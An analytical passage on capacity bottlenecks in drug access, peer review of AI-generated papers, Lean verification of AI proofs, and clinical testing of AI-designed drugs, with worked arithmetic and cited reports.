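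Competition cut the price, and by 2017 one rival treatment cost $26,400. In 2019 Louisiana tried a subscription instead. If a state has $60 million a year for a drug that costs $20,000 a course, it can treat 3,000 people. Under a subscription, it pays the company the same $60 million and receives as many courses as it needs. The company's revenue doesn't fall, and extra pills cost little to make. The state has a reason to find as many patients as it can, because treating one more adds nothing to the drug bill.

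Prescriptions in Louisiana's Medicaid program rose several-fold. Washington State began a subscription the same year, but its prescriptions hardly changed, perhaps because the state had already dropped its strictest limits. Australia, which agreed in 2015 to pay about A$1 billion over five years, treated more people in the first year than in any later one. Numbers fell as doctors ran out of patients who already knew they were infected. Once a subscription removes the cost of an extra course, the main obstacle is finding patients.

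The United States still has many hepatitis C patients to find and treat. According to the CDC, only about a third of Americans diagnosed between 2013 and 2022 had evidence of being free of the virus. In June 2025, Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Van Hollen introduced a bill that would create a national subscription for the drugs and pay for testing and treatment programs.

### Weight-loss drugs and phased access

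A hepatitis C patient usually needs one course of treatment, while a health service may have to pay for a patient's supply of the new weight-loss drugs, such as tirzepatide (sold as Mounjaro), for many years. In a large trial, people on the highest dose of tirzepatide lost about a fifth of their weight, but patients who stop taking these drugs tend to regain most of what they lost.

In December 2024, NICE, the body that decides which treatments are worth their cost to England's National Health Service (NHS), recommended tirzepatide for about 3.4 million people but allowed the NHS up to 12 years to reach them all. The NHS planned to treat 220,000 of them, about 6 percent, in the first three years. When family doctors began prescribing tirzepatide in June 2025, patients generally needed a body mass index of at least 40 and four or more related illnesses, such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

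A drug can be good value for each patient and still too expensive to give to everyone at once. If treatment and support cost £1,500 per patient a year, treating 3.4 million people would cost £5.1 billion a year, nearly half of what the NHS in England spends on all medicines prescribed outside hospitals. Clinic staffing was another limit, because NICE wanted patients to receive help with diet and exercise, and many areas had few staff who could provide it.

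People who could pay did not have to wait. A University College London survey suggested that about 1.6 million adults in Great Britain had used such drugs to lose weight in the year to early 2025, most of them paying privately. In September 2025 the manufacturer raised the monthly list price of the highest dose from £122 to £330 for private buyers, but not for the NHS. The NHS therefore kept control of its budget, but access for everyone outside the narrow group it treated first depended on income.

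Phasing in a drug also lets a health service buy some of it later, when it may be cheaper. Patents on semaglutide, a similar drug, expired in several large countries in 2026, and competition should eventually lower prices in Britain as well. But people who wait for treatment stay at higher risk of diabetes and heart disease. California's Medicaid program instead stopped covering these drugs for weight loss in January 2026 to save money.

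### The Alzheimer's queue that didn't form

In *Assessing the Preparedness of the U.S. Health Care System Infrastructure for an Alzheimer's Treatment* (2017), Liu and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked what would happen if a drug that slowed Alzheimer's arrived in 2020. Patients would need a memory test, a visit to a specialist, a brain scan or spinal tap, and then regular infusions. Liu and colleagues calculated that patients would at first wait an average of 18.6 months because there were too few specialists, and that over the next twenty years about 2.1 million people would develop dementia while waiting.

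In July 2023, lecanemab became the first such drug to win full American approval, and donanemab followed a year later. But uptake was slow. Lecanemab's American sales were about $69 million in the third quarter of 2025, enough to cover about 10,400 people for that quarter at the list price of $26,500 a year. The true number was probably higher, because of discounts and because some patients took less frequent doses, but it was far below the millions in the forecast.

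Liu and colleagues had assumed that most older people would have regular memory tests and that a large share of those with early symptoms would want treatment, but the drugs turned out to be less attractive than expected. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. About one patient in eight had brain swelling, usually without symptoms, and a few patients have died of brain bleeding. In a group of older Minnesotans with early symptoms and signs of the disease in the brain, only 8 percent would have met the trial's entry rules.

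Clinics may have lacked capacity even though the numbers were low. If it takes months to see a specialist, some people give up or become too ill to qualify, and they never appear in the sales figures. But several of the steps that worried Liu and colleagues have become easier. In 2025, American regulators cleared a blood test that can replace many brain scans and approved a version of lecanemab that patients can inject at home after 18 months of treatment. If a better drug comes, more people may want it, and the queue RAND predicted could still form.

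NICE went further than phasing and said in June 2025 that neither drug's benefits justified its cost to the NHS. Slow uptake of a drug with small benefits can be a sound decision rather than a failure to absorb a windfall.

### Urgency, money and preparation

Urgency explains why governments paid for Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. But a high death toll doesn't always create urgency. Hepatitis C contributed to nearly 20,000 recorded American deaths in 2014, and states still made most patients wait for treatment. Covid threatened every voter and closed much of the economy, while hepatitis C spread slowly and was common among prisoners and people who injected drugs, groups with little political influence.

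Funding expanded vaccine manufacturing faster than it expanded delivery. By early 2021 the World Bank had made $12 billion available, mainly to help poorer countries pay for vaccination, but they had taken up little of it. Many of these countries still could not find doses to buy. Money also did little to persuade people who distrusted the vaccine.

Prior infrastructure helps explain Israel's fast start, and its absence helps explain why some African countries couldn't use doses before they expired. But a country doesn't have to be rich to build such infrastructure. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, built a network of treatment centers before the new cures arrived. In 2014 it negotiated a price of $900 a course, about 1 percent of the American price, and local manufacturers later made the drugs for much less. In seven months from October 2018, health workers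 tested almost 50 million people and offered free treatment to those infected. By then, a course of pills cost the government about $45, less than it spent on finding each patient.

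## AI-generated papers and proofs, and the capacity to check them

AI now produces research faster than people can deal with it, which causes two problems. Editors and reviewers spend time on weak papers that they mostly reject. Correct and important results, especially in mathematics, pile up because few people can understand them. Editors can ease the first problem by rejecting weak papers sooner, but this doesn't help good papers that need more attention than anyone has to give.

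### More papers for the same reviewers

Many scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen the papers but don't check whether they are correct. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

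These counts measure the moderators' workload and are weak evidence of how much of the new work is bad. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models raised scientists' output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the author's background. Some of those extra papers will be worth reading. But the paper also describes a project that automated the whole process and produced more than 400 economics papers in two months, enough to occupy many reviewers.

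Submissions to journals are growing quickly too. Josh Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use, reports that these journals received 33 percent more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The previous year's growth was 17 percent. Submissions rose by 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers in the first quarter of 2025, and by 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500. People who submit careless AI-written papers might well choose small journals, which have part-time editors and little help with screening.

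The 81 percent figure is weaker evidence of this than it looks. For a journal with 14 papers a quarter, it means about 11 more. Because the journals were sorted by their 2025 numbers, the small ones also include some that were having an unusually quiet quarter. A journal that alternates between 10 and 20 papers counts as small only when it has just received 10, so it then seems to double even though nothing has changed. Dahl says the data can't distinguish low-effort papers from legitimate growth.

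Editors have coped partly by turning away more papers without sending them to reviewers. Between 2022 and 2025, these "desk rejections" rose by 72 percent on Dahl's platform, while total decisions rose by 43 percent. For each paper they accepted, editors desk-rejected 1.69 in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17 percent. The papers may have got worse, or editors may have become stricter because they couldn't find enough reviewers.

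Established journals have the same problem. Submissions to *Management Science* rose from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. Bhargava and colleagues modeled what happens when reviewers' total time doesn't grow. If submissions rise by half, each paper gets a third less of that time, and in their model the average squared error in a reviewer's judgment of a paper's quality rises by up to half. A journal can keep its reviews as thorough as before, but then authors wait longer, as in the queues described earlier.

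Gartenberg and colleagues studied 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews at the journal *Organization Science*. Bhargava and colleagues cite their study for the conclusion that journals are finding it harder to pick out good papers while still deciding on time. The study is better evidence than a submission count because it includes what reviewers did with the papers. But it covers a single management journal, and a laboratory science in which each paper takes months of experiments may be harder to flood with submissions.

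### Limiting how much people submit

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose by about 4 percent in October, to 42,152, according to *Times Higher Education*. The total can keep growing under the limit because thousands of new authors can submit one paper each. One month is too short to judge the policy, though, and the rise might have been larger without it.

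Large teams can also avoid the limit by taking turns submitting, since it applies only to whoever submits a paper, but a researcher who works alone can't (telescoper, 2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count toward the limit, and that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory might get from a question to a result in days. Her objection is strongest for those few people, since most scientists write far fewer than 24 papers a year. But the limit does treat an author's third paper of the month the same way whether or not the work is careful.

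Punishing careless authors would be fairer if moderators could identify them. In May 2026, arXiv announced a ban on authors who submit AI content, but *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (*Inside Higher Ed*, 2026) reported doubts about whether it could identify such authors on a large scale. SocArXiv, a similar archive for social science, took a cruder approach. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it turned away papers about AI models, including good ones, for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators.

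### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers use AI as well. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had checked about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The software flagged about 21 percent of them as entirely machine-written. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but false alarms are unlikely to explain most of this one. Wrongly flagging 1 percent of human reviews would account for at most about 760 of the nearly 16,000 flagged reviews.

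The software can't measure how much thought went into a review. One reviewer may have read the paper closely and asked AI to turn rough notes into paragraphs, while another may have pasted in the paper and copied the answer. ICLR's reviewers build AI systems for a living, so reviewers in other fields probably use AI less.

Even when AI-written reviews are individually good, they can make a group of reviewers less useful. Journals ask several people because one may catch what another misses. If they all consult similar AI systems, they may all miss the same thing. When m reviewers make errors of the same typical size, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

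m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only one and a half.

Bhargava and colleagues think reviewers will use AI whether or not journals allow it, so they want journals to provide and supervise it. In their proposal, an AI system fitted to the journal's standards would examine each paper first. Its authors could respond to the criticisms, and human reviewers would then read the paper, the AI report and the response. Editors would still make the decision. The journal would keep records to measure how often the system was wrong and how much it influenced people.

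Whether this would help depends on how heavily reviewers rely on the report. Suppose it saves them enough work to halve the variance of each person's error. If their errors stay independent, three reviewers with the report are as good as six without it. If sharing the report gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, they are only as good as three without it, and at higher correlations the journal's decisions get worse. Nobody yet knows what the correlation would be, and Bhargava and colleagues say that finding a good arrangement will take a lot of experimenting. Authors would also learn what the AI system favors and write for it.

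### 722 manuscripts in a day

The flood of good results is easiest to see in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

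Each result took little computing to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service. Finding the solutions to an earlier set of ten open problems, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, cost about $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's customer prices. People then spent time turning the arguments into papers, so the full cost was higher.

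Human checking is much slower. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person almost 28 years. The world has enough mathematicians to share that work, but for many of the papers, only a few people know the subject well enough to check them, and they have their own research to do.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawals were 0.4 percent of the release, but they reflect only the problems people had noticed by then, so that figure isn't an error rate. The case shows how results that build on one another can fail together. When new papers arrive slowly, specialists have time to test one before others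 depend on it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

None of the three withdrawn papers came with a computer-checkable proof, though about 45 percent of the 722 had some code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a program checks each one against fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, whoever or whatever wrote it. The program rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument. Lean has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof pass, but such bugs are a much smaller worry than ordinary human or AI mistakes.

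People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it in Lean. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. For example, Lean would accept a proof of almost any claim about the whole numbers between 3 and 4, because no such numbers exist.

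Some statements are very hard to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the human proof of it fills thousands of pages. The company Axiom used AI to prove the theorem in Lean. The statement draws on a library of more than 250,000 lines, and being sure what it means requires understanding about 5,600 of them. When the blog post appeared in November 2026, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

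Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of those papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases proved the main result, and some of it was probably unfinished. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but differs from the usual one when mathematicians do calculus on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which specialists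 have to check in the usual way.

Even so, mathematics is the clearest case so far of AI helping to absorb its own output. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. People have to read about 2 percent of the code in Axiom's proof to be confident in all of it, whereas Catalini and colleagues assumed that checking would stay slow because it needs human time. Checking that the code runs takes little human work, though it can take a powerful machine. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author needed a computer with 96 processor cores to run it.

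Formal proof has drawbacks too. Later proofs reuse the definitions in a library, so a careless definition can cause trouble for years. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven experts welcome AI's help but warn that a rush to put everything into Lean would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Formal proof also works only for claims that people can state exactly. A program can confirm that a biologist's statistics follow from the data, but it can't confirm that the samples were clean.

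### Credit and understanding

A proof can be correct and correctly stated, and still leave mathematicians dissatisfied. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that one of them posted on his blog (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems was always a means to understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they nearly always had to find new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI company can publish a solution without any of that. The medalists fear that mass production of true-or-false answers will damage the field, which also depends on open problems to train its students.

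More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but not everyone agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed, and that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. That is true, but people wrote every part of that proof, so somebody had understood each piece, whereas an AI proof may have parts that nobody has understood.

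The declaration offers no evidence that mathematicians' understanding has declined, and a few months of AI results would be too short a time to find any. The harm from an unread proof also depends on what people want from it. An engineer may only need to know that a method works. Proofs don't expire as vaccines do, so a backlog delays new ideas but doesn't destroy anything. Students are the most exposed, because they can lose years of work overnight if AI solves their thesis problem.

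Universities could reduce that harm by changing what they reward. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which 32 mathematicians produced after a meeting in October, recommends giving credit for independent proofs and partial progress even when AI has reached the same result. It also recommends that departments value turning a verified AI proof into something people can read. This would reward people for doing the slowest remaining step. The report acknowledges that many of its changes may put more work on faculty for a while, and hiring committees will find clear exposition harder to compare than a list of theorems.

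Disputes over credit are harder to settle. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the risks it lists include convincing proofs with nearly invisible errors, AI results that fail to cite the human work behind them, and dependence on closed commercial systems. *Quanta Magazine* reported in November 2026 that the declaration reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic names its model Claude as the author.

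In September 2026, OpenAI's model resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can break down in finite time. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. A formal proof in Lean can't settle these questions, because it doesn't record where its ideas came from. Researchers who begin to suspect that AI companies learn from their private work may stop using the tools that would help them check and understand the new results.

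### Expert panels

After the dispute, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about joining an outside advisory board. They instead formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine unpaid members. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality rules.

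AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asks companies to search the literature for earlier versions of their models' ideas, put proofs into Lean where possible, and publish the prompts, time and cost behind each result. It also asks them to report how many similar problems their models failed to solve, and to fund efforts to understand the proofs without directing those efforts. A week later, OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published figures on attempted problems and promised to fund workshops, though it named no sum. It released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but AGMAI had asked for one for every result. It also put the papers in its own repository, although AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controls. AGMAI acknowledges that it has no power over companies' decisions.

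Panels that examine a single result have been quick. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, reports that the committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The proof-checking software, Lean, had confirmed the logic, but noticing the missing credit required people who knew the field.

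The other case was more urgent. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and governments are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The main result is an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Such an attack can be a huge theoretical advance and still be too slow to use. As a rough illustration, a problem of size 1,024 might take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps by an exponential method, 2¹⁰⁰ by a quasi-polynomial one and 2³⁰ by a fast one.

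The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, responded almost at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, also dated November, found that the attack doesn't break the two American standards based on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue switching to the new standards. On December 3, NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them. The panel must have seen the results by the day Anthropic published them, so part of its speed came from advance notice.

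Both panels also had an easier job than a journal reviewer. Anthropic's proofs, like OpenAI's, had already passed a machine check, so the experts could spend their time on what the results meant. The cryptographers had to answer a narrow question about standards that specialists had studied for years. Both results were also important enough that busy people agreed to drop other work. Few of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release will get that much attention, and the same small group of experts can't do this every week, especially without pay.

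Someone therefore has to choose which results get a panel. A reader who replied to Dahl's article suggested that journals do something similar, giving every paper a light check and saving full peer review for those where it matters most. This would use scarce experts well if editors could recognize the important papers before anyone had examined them. AI could do some of the sorting, but if it consistently underrated one kind of paper, no human reviewer would see those papers and discover the mistake.

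## AI-designed drugs, and the capacity to test and approve them

To find out whether a drug works, researchers have to give it to patients and wait. By July 2025, 63 companies had started human trials of 117 drug candidates that they had found or designed with help from AI, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), an online tracker. As of November 25, 2026, neither American nor European regulators had approved an AI-discovered drug.

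The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). By week 16 of a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for an existing pill. Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* says the drug was developed using AI, but not everyone accepts that label. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Biologists already knew which protein the drug should block.

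Rentosertib is less far along in testing, but AI chose both the protein it acts on and the molecule itself. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) describes an earlier 12-week trial with 71 patients in China. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less. Each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so luck could account for part of that difference. The Phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, and the first patient received a dose in September 2026.

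Insilico takes 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate for further testing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. That saves one to three years on a path to market that normally takes 10 to 15. Most of that time goes to steps that AI hasn't shortened, as in the earlier calculation about chains of steps.

### Why most candidates fail

Companies test drugs on people in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI gives these figures from the FDA:

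| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

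At these rates, about 6 percent of candidates pass all three phases. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* cites a higher estimate, 13.8 percent, which Wong, Siah and Lo calculated from more than 21,000 compounds. Most of the gap comes from phase 3, for which Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives an average success rate of 57.8 percent. Using that rate in the last row raises the product to 13 percent. The common claim that about 90 percent of candidates fail is therefore a fair round number. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a lower estimate, that fewer than 5 percent pass all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average.

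Animals and cells are poor guides to what a drug will do in people. Jack Scannell, who runs a small drug company, told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that nearly every drug that fails in people had presumably worked well in mice and cell lines. A drug can be safe and block the protein it targets, yet still do nothing for patients because that protein wasn't causing the disease.

So far, AI seems to have improved drug molecules but not the choice of what they should act on. Candidates from AI companies have passed phase 1 about 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically, but only about 40 percent have passed phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests the biological idea behind it. Even the phase 1 advantage may come partly from choosing easier projects. Bender and colleagues,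 cited in that review, note that most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between AI-assisted programs at small drug companies and other programs at similar companies. The AI-assisted programs had a 75 percent success rate in phase 1, much higher than the others, but did no better in phase 2.

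BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* is more optimistic, because the 40 percent phase 2 rate is still above an industry average of 29 percent. However, the AI companies had completed only ten trials. Even if all ten were in phase 2, an ordinary 29 percent chance of success would produce at least four successes about one time in three. Some well-known AI candidates have also failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 had limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped developing another drug after a competitor's results suggested it wouldn't work well.

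Better results in phase 1 alone also make phase 2 more crowded. If 85 of every 100 candidates pass phase 1 instead of 50, companies need 70 percent more phase 2 trials. The number of successful drugs rises only if they can find patients for those trials.

### More candidates or better ones

Suppose the world can test 100 drug candidates a year and 10 percent of them succeed, so patients get 10 new drugs. If AI produces 1,000 candidates a year of the same quality, patients still get 10 new drugs, and the other 900 candidates wait or never enter a trial. If AI instead raises the success rate to 30 percent, the same 100 trials produce 30 new drugs. A larger pool helps only if companies can tell which candidates are better before testing them in people, and they have been bad at this.

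The number of places depends on how large and how long trials are. When the system runs steadily,

new drugs per year = success rate × patients in trials ÷ (patients per trial × years per trial).

Suppose 60,000 patients are in trials at any time, and each trial needs 300 of them for two years. The system would complete 100 trials a year. Halving the length of each trial would double the number of new drugs each year, and so would doubling the success rate. Doing both would quadruple it, though payers and clinics would have to cope with four times as many new treatments.

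Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* offers a rough real-world parallel to this example. The drug pipeline doubled, but the FDA still approved several dozen new drugs a year, including 50 in 2024. This comparison understates what the extra research has achieved, because some recent candidates haven't had time to reach approval.

Many of the extra candidates also resemble one another. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) counted about 13,600 pairs of a drug and the biological target it acts on, and a quarter of them involved 37 targets, or about 90 drugs per target. The number of new targets that companies tested each year fell from around 100 before the pandemic to 30 in 2024.

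AI may increase this crowding. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarizes the biotech investor Bruce Booth's argument that AI models work best on the proteins and chemistry in their training data. Small teams can therefore design good molecules for popular targets and then compete for the same patients, toxicology laboratories and manufacturers. If a target turns out not to matter, all the drugs aimed at it fail. If it does matter, patients benefit from a choice of drugs, and competition can cut prices, as it did for hepatitis C.

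Booth compares this with the sequencing of the human genome. In 2001, a report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that the genome would lead companies to pursue many unproven targets, which would raise costs and failure rates. The industry became less productive for much of the following period, though other things could have caused that. Booth expects AI to lower productivity for three to five years and then raise it.

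### Amodei and Teslo on faster trials

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI will "jam or overload" the regulatory system unless governments reform it. He expects far more drug candidates, including drugs for diseases that nobody has treated successfully and entirely new kinds of therapy, and he expects them to be safer and more effective. Candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the system, partly because regulators assume that most of them won't work and may be dangerous. If AI makes that assumption wrong, some testing will become unnecessary.

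Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. These methods include computer models of how a drug moves through the body, predictions of toxicity that would replace some animal tests, and better choices of dose. He also proposes synthetic control arms, which compare treated patients with data on other patients so that a trial needs fewer people on a placebo. He wants to develop more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as a blood test, that stand in for outcomes like survival. He would also create more flexible routes to early approval for drugs that work unusually well.

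In an earlier interview, Amodei speculated that better drugs might cut trials to one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for more and faster trials, argues in response that he confused the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. A good drug doesn't make it quicker to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, or to see whether they are still healthy three years later.

Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, so researchers can predict fairly well which drugs will work. 83.7 percent of osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase 3, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a typical phase 3 trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

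By the formula above, if all 60,000 trial patients were in four-year osteoporosis trials of 12,000 people each, the system would complete 1.25 trials a year. Even with an 83.7 percent success rate, it would produce about one new drug a year.

Companies may also be discouraged from working on osteoporosis because doctors already have cheap, effective drugs for it, which limits what a new one can earn. The high success rate may also come partly from companies entering such expensive trials only with their strongest candidates. But Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that private companies invested 112 percent more in blood cancers, where about 92 percent of FDA approvals used surrogate endpoints, than in solid tumors, where about half did. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent. If trials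 stay slow, AI may therefore improve treatment for diseases where drugs show results quickly, but do much less for aging and other slow conditions.

Teslo separates success from speed too sharply, because trials of more effective drugs need fewer patients. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the benefit's size. If one drug needs a trial of 400 patients, a drug that works twice as well needs only about 100. Amodei makes this point in the June essay, and Teslo acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug is overwhelmingly effective. More effective drugs could make even osteoporosis trials much smaller.

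But a smaller trial is worse at detecting harm. If a drug seriously injures 1 person in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, compared with 26 percent for a trial that gives it to 300. Testing a small sample can miss a serious danger, as happened with the tests that missed live virus in Cutter's polio vaccine. And however strong a drug is, researchers must follow patients for three years to learn its effects over that period.

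Teslo and Amodei agree that regulators should accept more surrogate endpoints, but disagree mainly about how much AI can achieve before trials speed up. Teslo argues that AI models have learned mostly from data on cells and animals, so predicting effects in people better will require far more data from early human trials. Amodei is more open to the possibility that simulation will improve first. The phase 2 results so far fit Teslo's view better, although most of the drug candidates tested came from older AI systems.

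### Where the delays are

Roland reports that drug development took as long in 2025 as in any year of the past decade. Trials took longer, largely because researchers struggled to enroll patients, and companies left longer gaps between trials. AI could shorten those gaps by preparing documents and analyzing results. It can also help match patients to trials, but it can't increase the number of people who have a rare disease. Pearlman adds that extra funding doesn't multiply patients or trial sites.

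A lack of money might still limit some companies. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) blamed slow progress partly on a shortage of investment in biotech. Roland's figures for all of 2025 suggest that the industry overall had no such shortage, since funding stayed well above its pre-pandemic level.

The FDA's final review is a small part of the seven to eight years. After a two-month initial check, the agency aims to decide within ten months on an ordinary application and within six on a priority one. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that would reduce the wait to one or two months for selected drugs. Cutting a 12-month review to two months would shorten a 90-month process by only 11 percent.

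An increase in AI-designed candidates would also take time to reach the final reviewers, because a company applies for approval only after its trials. If the number of trials can't grow, the number of applications can't grow much either, however many candidates AI designs. The FDA staff who give permission for first tests in people would see more applications much sooner, since any company with a candidate and some animal data can apply to them.

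Staffing could then become a problem. In March 2025, the American health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it said drug reviewers would keep theirs. Regulators are starting to use AI themselves. According to Roland, Japan's drug regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer and published a plan for using AI in its work.

### What faster approval would save and risk

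In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that regulators identify the uncertainty each required test should resolve. They say regulators should accept a validated model or a small study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomized trial when nothing else can.

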